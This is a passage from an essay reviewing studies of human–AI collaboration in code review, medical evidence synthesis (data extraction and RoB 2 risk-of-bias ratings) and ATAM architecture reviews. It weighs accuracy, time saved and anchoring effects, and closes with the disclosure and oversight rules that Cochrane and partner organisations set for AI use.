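| GPT-4's review | 50% (median) | 11.8 | 56 minutes | 3.7 |
| List of all planted faults | usually 100% | 9.6 | 57 minutes | 3.8 |

GPT-4's reviews contained 42 percent of the planted faults on average, and developers working alone found about 50 percent. If GPT-4 and the developers had missed faults independently, together they would have found roughly 71 percent (1 − 0.58 × 0.50). The expected figure is lower because both find the easy faults, but one would still expect some gain over developers working alone, and there was none.

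This may be because the developers kept 7.1 of GPT-4's 8.8 issues on average and mostly commented on the lines it had flagged. Their longer reviews consisted largely of minor points. Two outside developers gave the additional issues from GPT-4 an average severity of 1.6 out of 3, compared with 2.2 for the planted faults.

Better models catch more than GPT-4 did, and the third condition gives some idea of how developers would respond to their reviews. In that condition, the developers accepted the correct findings but saved no time, because they still had to read each comment and check it against the code. The differences in time were not statistically significant, though with so few reviews the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which tests newer code review systems, still cites such results as a warning against trusting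 model-written reviews too much.

Results from companies are mixed. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), developers accepted 73.8 percent of a review bot's comments, but the average time to close a proposed change rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, although it fell by almost half on one project. The study compared closing times before and after the company introduced the bot, so other changes at the company may have contributed to the differences.

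*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared a tool that showed its review at the start with one that developers could consult when they wanted. The developers, who worked at a Swedish company, generally preferred to see the review first, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. People may therefore prefer the arrangement that influences them most.

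### Evidence from medical reviews

Assistance looks more useful for extracting data from trial reports, such as the number of patients in each group. In a pilot test described in *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two researchers were 80 percent accurate alone and 85 percent accurate with a model called LEADS. Their average time per item fell from 114 to 83 seconds. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* reports a larger saving of 22 minutes per study, after counting the time people spent checking.

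A randomised trial, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, found a smaller effect. Extraction took 27.5 minutes on average with a model and 34.5 without one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Accuracy was 100 percent with and without the model, so the task was too easy to show whether the model improved or reduced accuracy.

A reviewer can check extracted data quickly by looking for the number in the report. Risk-of-bias ratings require more judgement, and fewer studies have tested people working with models on them. In *Language models for data extraction and risk of bias assessment*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Moonshot-v1-128k and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 107 trials of complementary medicine. Accuracy was at least 95 percent for the models alone and at least 97 percent with human involvement. These figures cover both extraction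 and appraisal, and are far higher than the agreement models have usually reached on RoB 2.

The time saved on RoB 2 is also uncertain. In the test by Huang and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 1.9 minutes per trial and the human reviewers took 31.5. But the model worked alone, and a person who checks its ratings properly still has to read the trial.

In early 2024, Chintalapati and colleagues had two experts assess 276 trials with RoB 2 by editing draft answers from GPT-3.5. The experts replaced 42.4 percent of the model's answers. They rated 47 trials high-risk, while the model alone would have rated 101 that way. Nobody tested whether the answers the experts kept were right.

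In the full dataset, experts working without the tool rated about 44 percent of another 245 trials high-risk, compared with 17 percent of the trials they assessed with it. Different trials and a different mix of experts could explain the gap. The model's ratings were more severe than the experts', so the gap can't simply come from experts moving towards them. To find out how the model's drafts affect experts' ratings, researchers would have to assign the same trials at random to experts working with and without the drafts.

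Human review can also make a good assessment worse. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. One likely reason is that experts sometimes reject correct advice because they distrust algorithms.

### The model drafts and the expert edits

An expert who reviews a model's draft assessment doesn't have to search for passages or write up findings. Review works best when checking an answer is faster than producing it, as with data extraction. It doesn't catch errors that look plausible or problems that the draft doesn't mention.

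With RoB 2, an expert reviewing the model's answers still considers every question and may notice a problem the model overlooked. An architect editing the model's list of risks would need to go back to the scenarios and ask what could go wrong in each to find missing risks, which would reduce the effort saved.

### Both judge before comparing

Experts can avoid anchoring on the model's answers by recording their own first. In *Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Post-COVID-19 Condition*, a review of clinical studies, two authors finished their RoB 2 ratings before looking at those from four Claude models. Tufano and colleagues recommend the same order for code reviews, but warn that it won't save time.

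Using a model with human review can save time when the model replaces one of two people who would normally assess everything. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues propose this for data extraction in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*. One person and the model each extract the data, then a second person compares the two results and settles any differences.

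Replacing one of two RoB 2 reviewers with a model might save a team roughly 46.5 hours on 100 trials. At 31.5 minutes per trial, the team would save 52.5 hours of reviewing. If disagreements were as common as in the test by Gandhi and colleagues, the team would have 54 to settle instead of 30, and at 15 minutes each, the additional 24 would take six hours.

As in the similar estimate by Rose and colleagues, the saving comes from removing a person who might have caught errors that the model misses. Errors that the reviewer and the model share also remain, because nobody discusses ratings on which they agree. When they disagree, whoever decides the rating should check the trial report and not just choose the more convincing explanation.

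A person and a model can complement each other when they list problems freely. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT reviewed 179 code changes that people had already reviewed. It raised only 10 percent of the points the people had made, but about 40 percent of the issues only it raised were meaningful. Combining the lists would therefore identify more real problems, but someone would have to reject an even larger number of the added comments.

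### The model takes only some criteria

A team can also let the model assess the criteria on which it performed well in testing and have people assess the rest, as van der Kuil and colleagues suggest for their reporting checklist. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) proposes a similar division for data extraction, with three levels of automation depending on how complex the task is and how much harm an error could do.

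For RoB 2, selective reporting would be the obvious candidate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched Huang and colleagues' reviewers on 93.8 percent of ratings in that domain, compared with 55 to 65 percent for deviations from the intended treatment. But when the researchers compared the model's selective reporting ratings with Cochrane's published ones, agreement was 73.8 percent. Whether a criterion qualifies can therefore depend on whose conventions the team follows.

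Having the model rate one of the five domains may save the expert little time. If the domains take equal time, it saves about six minutes of the half hour, and probably less because the expert still has to read the trial for the other four. The model's errors in that domain then remain in the result unless someone audits a sample. At 93.8 percent agreement, that would be about six ratings in every 100 trials. The experts may also get out of practice, which Medical Economics reports has happened to endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies.

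None of the three studies that tested models on ATAM measured accuracy separately for each step, so an architecture team would have to run its own tests before dividing the work this way.

### What the meeting is for

ATAM is also meant to bring stakeholders together and clarify what they need from the system. A model's report on the online shop could describe the tradeoff between fast orders and the risk of selling the same item twice. In a meeting, the sales manager might say that slow confirmations lose customers, and the head of customer service might answer that double sales do more harm. They could then agree on a limit for each, and the architect would be there to question those limits.

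If the report replaces the meeting, it may record the tradeoff without anyone having agreed to it. The architect may also never learn that the two managers want different things. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) raises a similar objection to fully automated code review, which would lose knowledge sharing, the team's awareness of each other's work and the sense of joint ownership. Nobody seems to have measured how much of this an ATAM review would lose.

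A model can still help people prepare for the meeting, for example by listing questions the documents don't answer. It would be safer to show its scenarios only after the stakeholders have proposed their own, because a polished list at the start could anchor the discussion and the vote.

### When the alternative is no review

Supporters of model-written drafts can reply that most of these losses don't apply to an organisation that would never hold the meeting. They can add that a draft takes so little to produce that it is worthwhile if it leads an architect to one serious risk nobody had considered.

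This is a good argument when the alternative is no review. It fails if managers cancel a review they would otherwise have held, or treat a draft that lists no serious risks as proof that the design is sound. A small company could reduce the second danger by having its architect spend an hour writing down concerns before reading the draft.

Cochrane's group for rapid reviews, which are faster and less thorough than full systematic reviews, accepts a version of the argument. *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews* (Gartlehner, Nussbaumer‐Streit and colleagues, 2025) encourages teams with only one reviewer for a task to use AI as a second check. One person screening abstracts misses an estimated 13 percent of relevant studies, so even an imperfect check may help. But here the model adds to a person's work, whereas an architect who only reads a draft may not have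 done any analysis.

### What the owners of the methods require

In November 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which set standards for evidence reviews, published a joint position on AI. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues, 2025) allows review authors to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. Review authors remain responsible for the result, and people must oversee the AI's work.

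Authors must declare any AI that makes or suggests judgements, including risk-of-bias ratings. A draft that an expert later edits therefore counts. They should report:

- the name and version of the tool and the date they used it
- what they used it for and which parts of the review it affected
- why it is suitable for this particular review, with evidence from tests
- any financial or other interest they have in the tool
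- its limitations and how these might affect the review

Reviewers should also plan their use of AI in the review's protocol, before the work begins, and may need to pilot it on their own topic. The statement doesn't set a minimum accuracy or specify whether reviewers should make their own judgements before seeing the model's, although the order can affect how much they defer to it.

Gartlehner and colleagues are stricter, saying that in a Cochrane rapid review, AI may not fully automate any step and a person must verify all of its output. A team could therefore not leave even one RoB 2 domain entirely to a model, however well the model had performed in tests.

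These rules may change. The joint statement builds on recommendations called RAISE. According to a presentation on the National Academies website, the developers of RAISE had updated it twice since the second version came out in summer 2025. Gartlehner and colleagues also plan to review their position regularly.

An architecture review usually goes to the organisation that commissioned it, not to a journal that could enforce such rules. That organisation would have to decide for itself what its architects must disclose and what a model may do.
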